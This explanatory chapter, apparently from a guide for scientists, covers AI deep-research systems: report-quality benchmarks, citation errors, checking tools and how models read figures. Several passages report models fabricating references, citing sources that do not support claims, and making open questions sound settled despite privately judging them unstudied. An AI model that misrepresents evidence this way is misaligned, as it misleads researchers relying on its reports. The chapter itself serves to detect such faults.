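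Expert reports would not get full marks on such checklists either. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined 3,079 Chinese financial reports to find which questions analysts usually address in each type of report. A typical report addressed only 54% of the questions for its type. When they graded AI reports only on the questions that one expert had addressed, scores rose by 10.5 points and the ranking of the systems changed considerably. Benchmarks that take their criteria from a single expert article therefore partly measure agreement with that author's choices.

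### What newer systems do better

Newer models write better reports. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models in the same scaffold in August 2026 on 203 practical requests, including some about academic literature. In all three pairs of successive models, the newer one scored higher. Claude Opus 5 scored 56.1%, against 41.9% for Opus 4.8, and the newer models from two Chinese developers gained 11 and 12 points. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 63.4% overall but below 50% on a fifth of the requests.

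The LongCat Team reran *ResearchRubrics* with 2026 products.

| System and model | All criteria | Explicit requirements | Implicit requirements | Synthesis | Citation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat | 79.8 | 87.0 | 79.5 | 78.9 | 65.0 |
| ChatGPT, GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.2 | 83.6 | 70.4 | 69.1 | 64.4 |
| Claude, Opus 5 | 72.9 | 79.6 | 70.6 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemini, 3.7 Flash | 64.9 | 76.4 | 60.3 | 60.4 | 32.7 |

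OpenAI's system scored about eight points higher than in 2025. Gemini scored slightly lower, but the 2026 test used a Flash model, from Google's faster and cheaper line. The 2025 paper reported each category's share of failures rather than its pass rate, so the improvement on implicit requirements can't be measured directly. All four systems still do worse on implicit requirements than on explicit ones, but ChatGPT, Claude and LongCat now score even lower on citation quality.

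Systems have also become good at doing what the user explicitly asks. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) graded nine systems on 40 requests in November. ChatGPT's deep research, now running on GPT-6, came first with 83.1, followed by LongCat with 82.6. Both scored above 93 for meeting the request's requirements. Several of the researchers work at Meituan, which makes LongCat, so their ranking of LongCat deserves some caution. ChatGPT scored lower for reasoning (74.8) and synthesis (73.7), but those two scores come from comparisons with the other eight systems' reports, so they don't show that it reasons worse than it follows instructions. The LLM judge agreed with people on which report had better evidence only 59% of the time.

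Deep-research systems have improved least at including all the relevant content. DeepResearch Bench II checks reports for specific facts and inferences from expert articles. The LongCat Team found that ChatGPT's report contained 42% of the facts this benchmark required. OpenAI's o3-based system scored 40% in the earlier results that Huang and colleagues list, though the two tests may have used different judges. The four 2026 systems scored between 81% and 87% for presentation. A 2026 report is therefore likely to look complete while leaving out more than half of what an expert included.

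*DRBench Pro* separates two kinds of omission. Huang and colleagues used Wikipedia to build trees of related facts, with about 300 criteria per request. Breadth is how many of the main directions a report covers, and depth is how far it follows the chains of facts within them. The overall score for a request is the geometric mean:

coverage = √(breadth × depth)

A report with 80% depth but 20% breadth gets 40%, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 53% breadth and 62% depth. All 16 systems scored higher for depth than for breadth, though the depth formula favours this result by giving most weight to a report's best-developed directions. GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary web search scored 48%, slightly below the older o3 Deep Research, so a newer model does not always cover more. An earlier Claude model wrote the criteria, which might have helped Claude.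 When Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, rebuilt ten of the tasks, Claude still led, but by a smaller margin.

### After the user steps away

In most deep-research runs, the user sends a request and comes back to a finished report. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) studies how the information in the request affects each stage of such a run.

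In one study, researchers gave agents pairs of requests that were identical except for one sentence about the user. In one pair, a student asked for a two-week backpacking itinerary in Southeast Asia, and the message ended with "Also, I am male" in one version and "Also, I am female" in the other. The main study had 272 runs on 24 tasks, all in Chinese, with models from five families. The agents received no further human input. The researchers tracked what the agents searched for, opened, wrote in drafts, and finally recommended.

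Language models then labelled each text by whether it reflected one version of the user, the other, both or neither, without being told which version the agent had received. For each pair, the researchers computed

d = (s₁ − s₂) / 2

where s₁ and s₂ are the labels for the two runs, coded +1 if the text reflected the first version of the user, −1 if it reflected the second and 0 for both or neither. If each text reflected only its own user, d is 1. If the sentence made no difference, d is 0.

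The average was 0.83 for final reports and 0.15 for search and reading requests. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but other results fit the same pattern. In an exploratory part of the study, both versions of the user led agents to the same broad subtopic in 363 of 390 comparisons, although the agents divided their searches among the subtopics differently. When prompts contained two such facts about the user, none of the agents' 266 search and reading requests reflected both, while 25 of the 29 final reports that could be labelled did.

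In 84 of the 86 runs where the agent searched and saved a draft, it saved the first draft only after it had finished searching, so a gap found during writing could not prompt another search. The agent also rarely changed its recommendations once it had written them down. In 41 cases, the draft reflected the user's situation and the agent then revised the text, often extensively. The final version still reflected the user's situation in 39 of them.

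The results concern the direction of the advice, not its quality, so a report can suit the user and still be wrong. The judges settled on a label for both final reports in only 63% of pairs, and the surviving human check covers just 13 items. Most of the main tasks used the models' lowest reasoning setting, so longer runs might give different results.

Still, an agent may use a scientist's background mainly to shape its conclusions, after running much the same search it would have run for anyone. If the epidemiologist mentions that she advises hospitals, the report may address hospital managers but rely on the same forestry papers a park planner would have received.

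### What the user can decide

It is therefore safer to turn background into instructions about evidence. For the shade question, a request could be:

> Does street-tree shade reduce ambulance calls on hot days? Cover studies published from 2000 to June 2026 in epidemiology, urban forestry and climate research. Leave out studies that measure only air temperature. The readers are public-health researchers. For each study, give the outcome, the number of people or calls, and how it adjusted for income. Where studies disagree, report both results and the most likely reason. If part of this request is unclear, choose an interpretation, state it and continue.

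The dates matter because agents in *LifeSearch* sometimes used current data when the request set an earlier cutoff. The last sentence is there because GPT-5.6 Sol and one other model sometimes asked the user a question during that test, and the run ended without a report because nobody was there to answer. The line about income makes an implicit requirement explicit, and all the systems in the table above handle explicit requirements better.

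If a product lets the user approve the plan, the best time to do so is after some preliminary searching but before the detailed reading. The user should look mainly for missing topics, because the agents may not research a topic that the plan omits. Polishing the plan seems less useful. In one of the LongCat Team's tests, combining three plans instead of using one raised the report's score from 81.7 to 85.1, but two further rounds of criticism left it at 84.9. A specialist can probably still improve the plan, since she may know of a paper that none of the agents found.

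One long run is convenient when the outline is settled. Several short runs give the user more control, because she can read the epidemiology part before deciding what to ask about forestry, but she then has to merge the parts and resolve any contradictions herself. Control is a better reason to split a project than quality, which probably improves only modestly, judging by the two points that LongCat's full system gained over a version with a single research agent.

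The LongCat Team cites a benchmark called Mr. Dre, in which systems followed new feedback when revising reports but damaged coverage or citations that had been fine before. It is safer to ask for changes to one section and compare the revised section with the old version than to ask for a new draft of the whole report.

Du and colleagues estimate that deep-research systems can reduce hours of desk research to minutes. The amount of computation varies widely between models. In *LifeSearch*, GPT-5.6 Sol took an average of 86 steps and produced 51,500 tokens per request, while Gemini 3.6 Flash took 18 steps and produced 14,900. Models that took more steps generally scored higher, though the extra steps may not be the reason. These token counts understate the cost of a run, because the model also processes its context again at each step. With an average context of 40,000 tokens, 86 steps would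 process about 3.4 million input tokens, although providers often charge less for repeated text. For many scientists, the time spent checking the report will probably be worth more than the price of the run.

### What a bad report looks like

Weak reports are often well written, so the signs are easy to miss. Here is an invented example from a report on the shade question:

> Research consistently shows that tree shade reduces heat emergencies, especially for older residents and in poorer districts. Results vary somewhat with local conditions, but experts agree that planting trees is an effective response to extreme heat.

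If every sentence links to the same review article, the passage depends on one source while seeming to draw on a body of research, and the claim about poorer districts may come from a single study that the review mentions in passing. A quick test is to count the different sources in a section and see how many claims would still have support if the most-cited source were wrong.

The phrase "vary somewhat with local conditions" may hide a real disagreement. A more useful version, also invented, would be:

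> Three of the five studies found fewer ambulance calls on shaded streets. The other two, the only ones that adjusted for income, found no difference. The benefit in the first three may therefore be partly because leafy districts are wealthier.

The second passage is less reassuring, but it shows the epidemiologist that income is the main problem she has to solve in her own study. It also contains numbers she can check.

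Missing specifics are another warning sign. *LifeSearch* found that fluent summaries often left out the values, dates or sources the user had requested. *RubricAtlas* does not count a comparison with an industry average when the analysis calls for a comparison with named competitors. The equivalent here would be a sentence about "typical cities" instead of the two or three cities most like hers.

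## Checking the citations and claims in an AI-written report

Specific numbers and citations make a report checkable, but someone still has to check them. This table lists five faults to look for. The examples are invented.

| Fault | Example in a report on shade | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | A study of ambulance calls in Lyon that nobody ever published | Search for the title in several databases |
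| Wrong details | A real study listed with the wrong co-authors | Compare each field with the publisher's record |
| Unsupported claim | "Shade cut ambulance calls by 12%", citing a study that measured only air temperature | Read the cited source |
| Missing source | "Most cities now plant trees for this reason", with no citation | Mark every factual sentence that has no citation |
| Misleading balance | Three real studies that found a benefit, without the two that adjusted for income and found none | Search separately for contrary evidence |

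Software can check whether a reference exists and whether its details are right. A person or another model has to read the sources to find the other faults.

### Invented references and wrong details

A paper accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, cited a nonexistent article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe", with a journal, volume and page numbers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) also describes subtler cases. One reference to a real paper left out two of its authors, added someone who had not worked on it, and gave the wrong conference and year. Another had a working identifier that led to an unrelated paper, so a reader who only checked that the link opened a real paper might have missed the error.

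Models invent many references when they work from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models without web search to supply the missing reference for each of 69 biomedical passages. The five models first released in 2026 invented a reference in 35% of their responses and got every detail right in 32%. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer about half the time, but it invented 21% of the references it did give. The test was hard because 50 of the passages had been published with an invented reference, and a suitable real paper may not always exist.

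Across all 26 models, when a reference was real and its identifier worked, the journal was correct 97% of the time but the author list only 52% of the time. When the list was wrong, the models had usually got the first author right and made up the rest, so checking only the first author's name is not enough.

Search tools nearly eliminate invented papers, at least in biomedicine. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked 4,863 citations from three open-weight models that could search biomedical databases, and only 0.7% of the identifiers did not exist. Web addresses were less reliable in older systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the addresses in reports from 2025. It counted an address as invented if the link failed and the Internet Archive had no copy. By that measure, 13.3% of the addresses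 from Gemini's deep research were invented, and 3.5% of those from OpenAI's, though some may have been real pages that the archive never saved. When three models could use a link checker while answering, dead links fell below 1%.

### How often invented references reach published papers

Two large audits in biomedicine reached very different results. In one, *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) looked up the references of about 2.5 million open-access papers in four databases. According to ThePrint, they found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Not all of these references come from AI, since paper mills and deliberate misconduct also produce them.

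In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the share of references with no matching title had risen from its level before ChatGPT. By August 2025, the increase was 0.21% of references on the biology preprint server bioRxiv, 0.27% in the biomedical archive PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social-science papers. They estimated 146,932 invented references across the four collections for all of 2025.

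Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central is 8,140 in August 2025 alone, scaled up from a 10% random sample of papers. That is about twice what Topaz's group found in more than three years of papers from the same archive. Differences in method probably explain most of the gap. Topaz's group counted individual references that had failed every check, so their total is something like a minimum. Zhao and colleagues estimated a statistical excess, which would also include any other growth in references that the databases don't cover. Both audits found an upward trend.

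Audits of NeurIPS 2025 disagree too. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 accepted papers and had people confirm each suspicious reference. It found 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that roughly one paper in twenty had at least two likely invented references. That count relies on an automated pipeline and includes real titles with substantially wrong author lists.

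Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked 17,842 papers from three language processing conferences. They confirmed invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, including 3.7% of the papers at EMNLP 2025. Someone should look at each flagged reference before accusing anybody, because only 295 of the 2,950 papers the software flagged turned out to contain an invented reference. The share was 77% among papers with four or more flagged references but 5% among those with only one, where the failed match is usually a parsing error.

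Peer review removes few of these references. Zhao and colleagues checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85% of the estimated invented references were still there.

### Real papers that do not support the claim

When models have search tools, citations that don't support the claim are a much bigger problem than invented papers. In Jeong's test, a model wrote that vaccine efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had remained at about 91%, which is roughly correct, but cited a real article about eyes that never mentions a vaccine. An LLM judge found that 15.9% of citations to real sources did not support their claims, and a judge from a different model family found 10.6%. People without medical training flagged fewer in a small check, so the true rate is uncertain. By either LLM judge's figures, unsupportive citations were at least ten times as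 common as invented identifiers.

Deep-research reports may be worse. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with web search on 130 research questions. For the 11 commercial models, released up to early 2026, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst. The method probably overstates the problem because it treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it. Some of the failures are therefore claims with no source.

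More searching made the citations less accurate, though the links worked just as well. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Newer models still overstate what the papers they cite did. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 40 research questions from newly accepted papers, with those papers removed from the search results. In 43 cases, an answer described a cited paper as covering the whole question or all but one part of it. A separate check of the cited papers found that 34 of these descriptions were wrong.

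### Missing sources and misleading balance

Little data exists on how often claims have no source, because most citation checkers look only at sentences with a citation. *DeepTRACE*, an audit of public systems from the GPT-5 period, found that large fractions of statements were not supported by any source the answer listed. It also found that answers to debated questions were often one-sided and very confident.

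Zyskind's study has the best recent measurement of misleading balance. When asked for a yes-or-no judgment, GPT-6 Astra correctly identified 98% of the 40 questions as unstudied, but its ordinary answers stated this plainly for only 8%. One question was whether a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict which personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol answered "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open", and cited a study that used other privacy settings and far more history per person. A report could similarly describe the epidemiologist's question as largely settled, citing real papers that measured something else.

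All six models had this problem. In a wider comparison of 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had larger gaps between their judgment and their ordinary answers.

### How software checks a whole report

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that covers uncited sentences as well as cited ones. A language model first splits the report into separate claims. For example, "Shade reduced calls by 12%, mostly among people over 65" becomes two claims, because a source might support one and not the other.

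The model then sorts the claims into six types. Type A claims have their own citations. Types B and C have none, but their support appears elsewhere in the report. Types D to F are structural sentences, claims that nobody could verify, and claims with no identifiable support. Only types A to C go on to the next step.

To find sources for an uncited claim, the model looks for earlier sentences that the claim depends on. If a report cites a study and writes two sentences later that "the effect disappeared after adjustment for income", that sentence inherits the study's citation. In symbols, the sources for a sentence s are

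V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(r₁) ∪ C(r₂) ∪ …

where C(s) is the set of citations in the sentence itself and r₁, r₂ and so on are the earlier sentences it relies on. The software fetches those sources, and a model judges whether they support the claim.

With GPT-5 mini, the extraction step found about 91% of the claims, and the support judgments reached an F1 of up to 92%. Checking claims in groups of 20 cost $3.46 per thousand claims. Sorting claims by type was the weak step, with an F1 of about 68%, so some claims are probably misclassified and never checked for support. The support check also excludes, by design, claims with no identifiable support, which are the ones a reader would most want to know about.

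Like other citation checks, this one does not show whether the cited page is correct. Wu and colleagues handle this by asking their model to judge both whether the original citation supports the claim and whether all the available evidence does. Their prompt also has categories for partial support and insufficient material, so a paywalled article does not count as contradicting the claim. None of these checks would reveal that a report left out the two income-adjusted studies.

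The verdicts also depend heavily on the checker. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim et al., 2026) ran five checkers on the same cited answers and got unsupported rates from about 3% to 18%. On human-labelled claims, the most lenient checker accepted 90% of the supported claims but flagged only 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest flagged 97% of the unsupported claims but accepted only 25% of the supported ones. Rates from studies that used different checkers, including most of those above, are therefore not comparable.

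Goo and colleagues propose choosing the checker's threshold with human labels. Someone collects n citations that people have judged unsupported, has the checker score them, and sorts the scores from low to high. The threshold is the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the share of unsupported citations the user is willing to miss. With 99 labelled citations and α = 0.1, k is 90, and the user flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th. This should catch at least 90% of unsupported citations, provided that the new ones resemble the labelled ones. It may flag many sound citations as well.

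### Which claims to check first

Most errors in a long report don't affect its conclusion, so it makes sense to start from the conclusion and work backwards. For the shade report, the epidemiologist could proceed like this:

1. Write the conclusion in one sentence and list the claims that would change it if they were false. There may be only five or ten. Whether the studies adjusted for income is certainly one of them.
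2. Open the source of each of these claims and find the passage. Compare the population, the outcome, the size and direction of the effect, and how confident the researchers were. An abstract is often not enough.
3. Look for what the report left out. Run a new search for studies that found no effect, and ask a model in a fresh session for a direct yes-or-no judgment on whether anyone has answered the question.
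4. Run a reference checker over the whole bibliography and look up by hand whatever it flags. Russinovich and colleagues' tool cost about four cents per paper in one large scan.
5. Check a random sample of the remaining claims.

It is worth asking a model to check its own citations separately. In Zyskind's test, models that received the cited papers again rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. Astra plainly stated that a question was open 95% of the time when its answer was built from these checks and the yes-or-no judgment, up from 8%. Telling models to begin an ordinary answer with their judgment helped much less, because the text that followed still made the question sound partly answered.

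### What a random sample can show

Suppose the epidemiologist checks 20 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. If a share p of all the claims is wrong, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

If a reader checks 20 claims and finds no errors, up to about 14% of the report's claims could still be wrong. Checking 60 with no errors lowers that limit to about 5%, and reaching 1% takes 300. When no errors are found, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of claims checked. If the reader finds one error in 20, the limit rises to about 22%.

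Checking twenty claims is enough to detect a really bad report. If 40% of the claims were unsupported, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. Twenty claims can't show that a report is good, since a report with 5% of its claims wrong would still produce a sample with no errors 36% of the time. The sample has to be random, and numbering the claims and drawing the numbers by computer avoids the temptation to pick those with short, free sources. Sampling comes last in the list because it treats all claims alike and can easily miss the one error that matters.

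### What authors have to disclose and answer for

Authors are responsible for everything they submit, including anything written by AI. Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has asked authors to disclose their use of AI and ruled out listing a chatbot as an author. arXiv threatens to ban authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check AI-generated content, such as invented references or placeholder data. After the ban, Tay explains, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before they can submit them to arXiv.

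Conferences have become stricter about invented references. The organisers of ACL 2026, a language-processing conference, rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted, after people confirmed that cited works did not exist. They expect authors to check by hand that every source exists and is relevant. ICLR 2026 also rejected every submission with a confirmed invented reference, according to Meiklejohn. In 2025, NeurIPS told its reviewers to flag such references, but according to the blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), its board's statement suggests the board was unsure what to do with affected papers.

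Kong and colleagues argue that, as AI assistance becomes routine, disclosure and responsibility matter more than detecting its use. The paper on the test of 26 models described above has a good example of disclosure. It states that the authors used Claude to help edit the manuscript and write analysis code, that they reviewed all of it, and that no language model helped classify the references.

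## Reading figures and tables, and assisting at the laboratory bench

Sometimes the evidence for a claim is in a figure. A heatwave study might report in its text that shaded streets had fewer ambulance calls, but show how many fewer only in a plot. A multimodal assistant can read the number off the plot for an epidemiologist, but if it misreads the plot, its answer will look just as precise.

### How a model takes in an image

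A digital image is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its colour. Multimodal models typically cut the grid into small squares called patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers that the model can process like a text token. In a simple version,

tᵢ = W xᵢ + pᵢ

where xᵢ contains the pixel values of patch i, W is a table of weights learned in training, pᵢ encodes the patch's position, and tᵢ is the resulting image token. If patches are 28 pixels square, each one has 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 pixel values, and a chart of 990 by 670 pixels becomes about 850 tokens.

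A vision encoder then combines information from different patches. *LabOS* (Cong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how training aligns the encoder's output with the language model's representations of text. The language model receives the image tokens together with the question and writes its answer as usual.

To read the height of a point, the model has to relate the patch that contains it to axis labels in other patches, without measuring distances as a person with a ruler would. Several features of scientific figures make this harder.

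Small labels become harder to read when software shrinks a large image before the model receives it. If a six-panel figure is shrunk from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, letters 24 pixels high become 6 pixels high, and a thin error bar may fade into the background. Multiple panels also make the model more likely to apply one panel's legend or scale to another. In drawings of molecules, a solid wedge marks a bond that points towards the reader and a hashed wedge marks one that points away, so a model that confuses the two can mistake a molecule for its mirror image.

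Models can miss thin features in dense plots. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 charts of the kind professionals use at work. One was a Sankey diagram, which shows flows as bands of different widths. Every model found the largest flow into one sector but missed the three thinner ones beside it. Models also often followed the right curve but misread its value. Possible reasons include using the wrong tick interval, rounding the value to the nearest printed label, and treating a logarithmic axis as linear. The point halfway between 1 and 10 on a logarithmic axis is about 3.2, but a linear reading gives 5.5.

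In 11 of 12 comparisons, the same model scored higher with more reasoning, but the median gain was only 4.5 percentage points. Garre and colleagues found that models often reasoned at length from a misread value without looking at the chart again.

### What cropping and code change

Cropping one panel out of the six-panel figure can keep the software from shrinking it, so the letters stay 24 pixels high and cover more patches. Enlarging a copy that has already shrunk does not bring the detail back, so the original image from the journal's website is a better input than a screenshot.

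A model that can run code can also find the pixel positions of two axis ticks and a data point, and calculate the value. If the ticks have values a and b, and the point is a fraction f of the way from a to b, then

linear axis: v = a + (b − a) × f

logarithmic axis: v = a × (b / a)^f

The model still has to identify the right point and the right kind of axis. Code also handles overlapping lines of the same colour poorly, and it can't supply a convention missing from the chart.

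Tools make a large difference on FigQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about figures from biology papers in the 2024 benchmark LAB-Bench. According to *Section 6*, a web summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model scored 79.7% without tools and 89.0% with them, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 58.5% to 75.1%. Mythos Preview therefore beat the human experts' score of 77.0% even without tools, and Opus 4.6 came close only with them. A specialist reading a figure from her own field, with the rest of the paper at hand, would probably do better than 77%.

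### What the scores show

Until recently, leading models struggled even to read an analogue clock or count the objects in a picture, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, from June 2026. On CharXiv, a benchmark of figures from preprints, the 2024 model GPT-4o answered 84.5% of the descriptive questions but only 47.1% of the reasoning questions. The best scores are now much higher. All the scores in this table are without tools, and Garre and colleagues collected the July ones.

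| Benchmark | Material | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| CharXiv | Figures from preprints in eight fields | 93% (July 2026) |
| ChartMuseum | Real-world charts, many needing visual reasoning | 86% (July 2026) |
| ChartQAPro | Charts, dashboards and infographics | 72% (July 2026) |
| ParseBench | Charts in PDF pages, to be turned into data | 65% (July 2026) |
| Chartography | Charts from professional practice | 73.4% (November 2026) |

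Garre and colleagues attribute many of the remaining errors on the older tests to mistakes in the answer keys, so 93% may be close to the highest possible score.

Results on Chartography have gone out of date quickly. In July, the best of 30 model configurations, GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning, scored 45.0%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* later reported 73.4% for Fable 5.2, up from 44.8% for Fable 5.1, along with 72.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 71.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The test has 100 charts, so first and third place are about two charts apart and the ranking means little. The questions and answers have also been public since the summer, and some may have ended up in training data.

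Garre and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, so the score does not show how often a model would misread an ordinary chart. They also published no human score. Some wrong answers were only slightly off. One question asked for the median height of four-year-old girls on a growth chart, to the nearest half centimetre. The paper gives the answer as 101.0 cm, while Surge AI, the company behind the benchmark, gives it as 100.5 cm on its website. The accepted range in both is 100 to 101 cm, so a model that answered 101.5 cm failed.

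Other failures would matter a great deal in practice. In one question, an engineer had to find the width of a riprap apron, a bed of rock that protects the ground where a pipe discharges water. The flow was below the range of the relevant curve. In that case engineers conventionally use the curve's lowest plotted value, which gives 30 feet. One model extended the curve, made up a formula and answered 44 feet.

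People seem to cope with visual clutter better than models do. *ChartMuseum* (2025) tested both on artificial images, and as the images became more complex, the models' accuracy fell considerably while people's stayed about the same. Those models are now old, so the gap may have narrowed.

In real work, the assistant must often find a figure before it can read it. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, replaced multiple choice with open answers and presented each question in three ways. The model received the figure alone, the whole paper, or only the question, and in the last case had to find the paper itself. Accuracy fell with each step. Models read figures well when they received them directly, and tables even better, but they had difficulty finding the right paper and then the right figure in it, even with web search. Across the whole benchmark,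 accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on similar LAB-Bench tasks. The models tested date from around the start of 2026 and include Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A user can avoid much of the problem by uploading the paper and naming the figure or table.

### Reading an effect size from a plot

Suppose the heatwave study has a plot of rate ratios. A ratio of 0.8 means shaded streets had 20% fewer ambulance calls than unshaded ones, and 1 means no difference. Each row has a square for the estimate and a horizontal error bar. The axis is logarithmic, with the 0.5 tick at pixel 200 and the 1.0 tick at pixel 500. In the row that adjusts for income, the square is at pixel 403 and the bar runs from pixel 310 to pixel 496.

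The square is 203/300 of the way from 0.5 to 1.0, so the estimate is

0.5 × 2^(203/300) ≈ 0.80

Reading the ends of the bar in the same way gives 0.64 and 0.99. If the bar is a 95% confidence interval, the study found about 20% fewer calls, and the interval just excludes 1, which would mean no difference.

A model that treats the axis as linear would report 0.84, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.99. A simple test can reveal this plausible-looking error. Intervals for ratios are usually symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so the estimate should be close to the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. For the correct reading, √(0.64 × 0.99) is 0.80, which matches the estimate. For the linear reading, √(0.68 × 0.99) is 0.82 instead of 0.84, a small difference but large enough to justify a second look.

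Misreading the right end of the bar by five pixels to the right would put it past 1 and make a statistically significant result look non-significant. Five pixels is much less than the width of one patch in the example above.

The most serious mistake would be to misunderstand what the bar represents. Some papers draw one standard error on each side of the estimate instead of a 95% interval. If this bar did that, it would look the same, but the 95% interval would run from about 0.52 to 1.22, and the study would have no clear evidence of an effect. Readers can usually tell which kind of bar it is from the figure's caption or, if not, from a p-value in the text. The p-value would be about 0.04 if the bar shows a 95% interval and about 0.30 if it shows standard errors.

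If the paper or its supplement has a table with the same result, the epidemiologist should use the table's numbers. She still has to check that she has the right row, since the table may list estimates with and without the income adjustment next to each other. The table may also compare unshaded streets with shaded ones instead of the reverse, so that 0.80 appears as 1/0.80, or 1.25. If there is no table, she can ask the assistant for the pixel positions it used and repeat the calculation. She can also test it on another point in the same plot, one whose value the text gives.

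### Making figures

Models can now make simple charts well enough for everyday use. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks from their work at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. They dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates this step. On a harder design task, the same model put too much information in its graph despite receiving many examples of Epoch's style, while one of Epoch's designers made a simple graph.

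Editing an existing chart is harder, at least for slightly older models. *From Charts to Code* (2026) is a benchmark of 2,186 tasks in which models write code to produce or change charts. On the editing tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged 72 for its code but only 33 for the quality of the resulting charts. Someone therefore has to look at the chart, even when the code runs and looks sensible.

The code is still worth asking for, because a chart drawn from code and a data file is much easier to check than a picture from an image generator. The epidemiologist can confirm that the code reads the right column, see whether it drops missing values, and compare a few plotted points with the data.

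### Guiding an experimenter through smart glasses

At the laboratory bench, LabOS, from Stanford and Princeton, combines agents that plan and analyse experiments with smart glasses that show the wearer a protocol one step at a time. The glasses stream video of the wearer's hands to a server in segments of about five to ten seconds. A model examines four frames per second, compares the experimenter's actions with the protocol, and sends back instructions or warnings, but the experimenter stays in control.

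Cong and colleagues collected more than 200 videos by seven researchers to test whether existing models could do this. Experts marked the steps and the mistakes, such as a break in sterile technique or a wrong incubation time. The best of four general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 2.86 out of 5 for reconstructing the protocol from a video. Leading models scored about 2 out of 5 for spotting mistakes. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better.

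Cong and colleagues then trained their own model on laboratory videos. The largest version detected errors with more than 90% accuracy on videos held back from training. These were only a tenth of the data, though, and many of them may resemble the training videos. False alarms also matter. A system that checks every ten seconds makes 360 checks an hour, so even a 5% false-alarm rate would interrupt the experimenter 18 times.

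In one trial, LabOS monitored researchers as they disabled a gene in heart cells grown from stem cells, and flagged problems as they worked. In another, it recorded an experienced scientist using a virus to deliver genes into stem cells, so that a novice could learn from the recording. Neither trial compared people working with and without LabOS's glasses, so it is unclear how many mistakes the system prevents.

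### Whether AI-written protocols work

Other systems write the protocol and leave the bench work to people. In July 2026, researchers asked Biomni, an agent from the start-up Phylo, to plan how to insert a short piece of DNA into a plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. According to *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Biomni chose the sequence to insert, designed a way to assemble the fragments, and planned how to grow the bacteria and check that the insertion had worked. One of Phylo's founders said that it had covered the whole process. However, Biomni did no laboratory work, so the test doesn't show whether the plan would succeed.

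Ross King, whose robot Adam tested its own hypotheses about yeast, says that AI-written protocols seem complete but are often unreliable. He compares them to a soufflé recipe given to an inexperienced cook. A protocol can fail because a step is wrong, or because it leaves out something experienced scientists do but don't write down. Cong and colleagues make a similar point about stem cells, where small differences in timing, handling or cell density can change the outcome.

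A direct test of King's objection would have scientists carry out AI-written and human-written protocols without knowing which was which, and count how many of each worked. *LABBench2* tests part of the objection by computer. In 14 cloning tasks much like Biomni's, a model must design the whole procedure, and software then simulates the steps to check whether they would produce the right DNA. In another 125 tasks, experts changed something in a working protocol, such as an incubation temperature, so that the experiment would clearly fail. The model receives the failed result and must find the cause.

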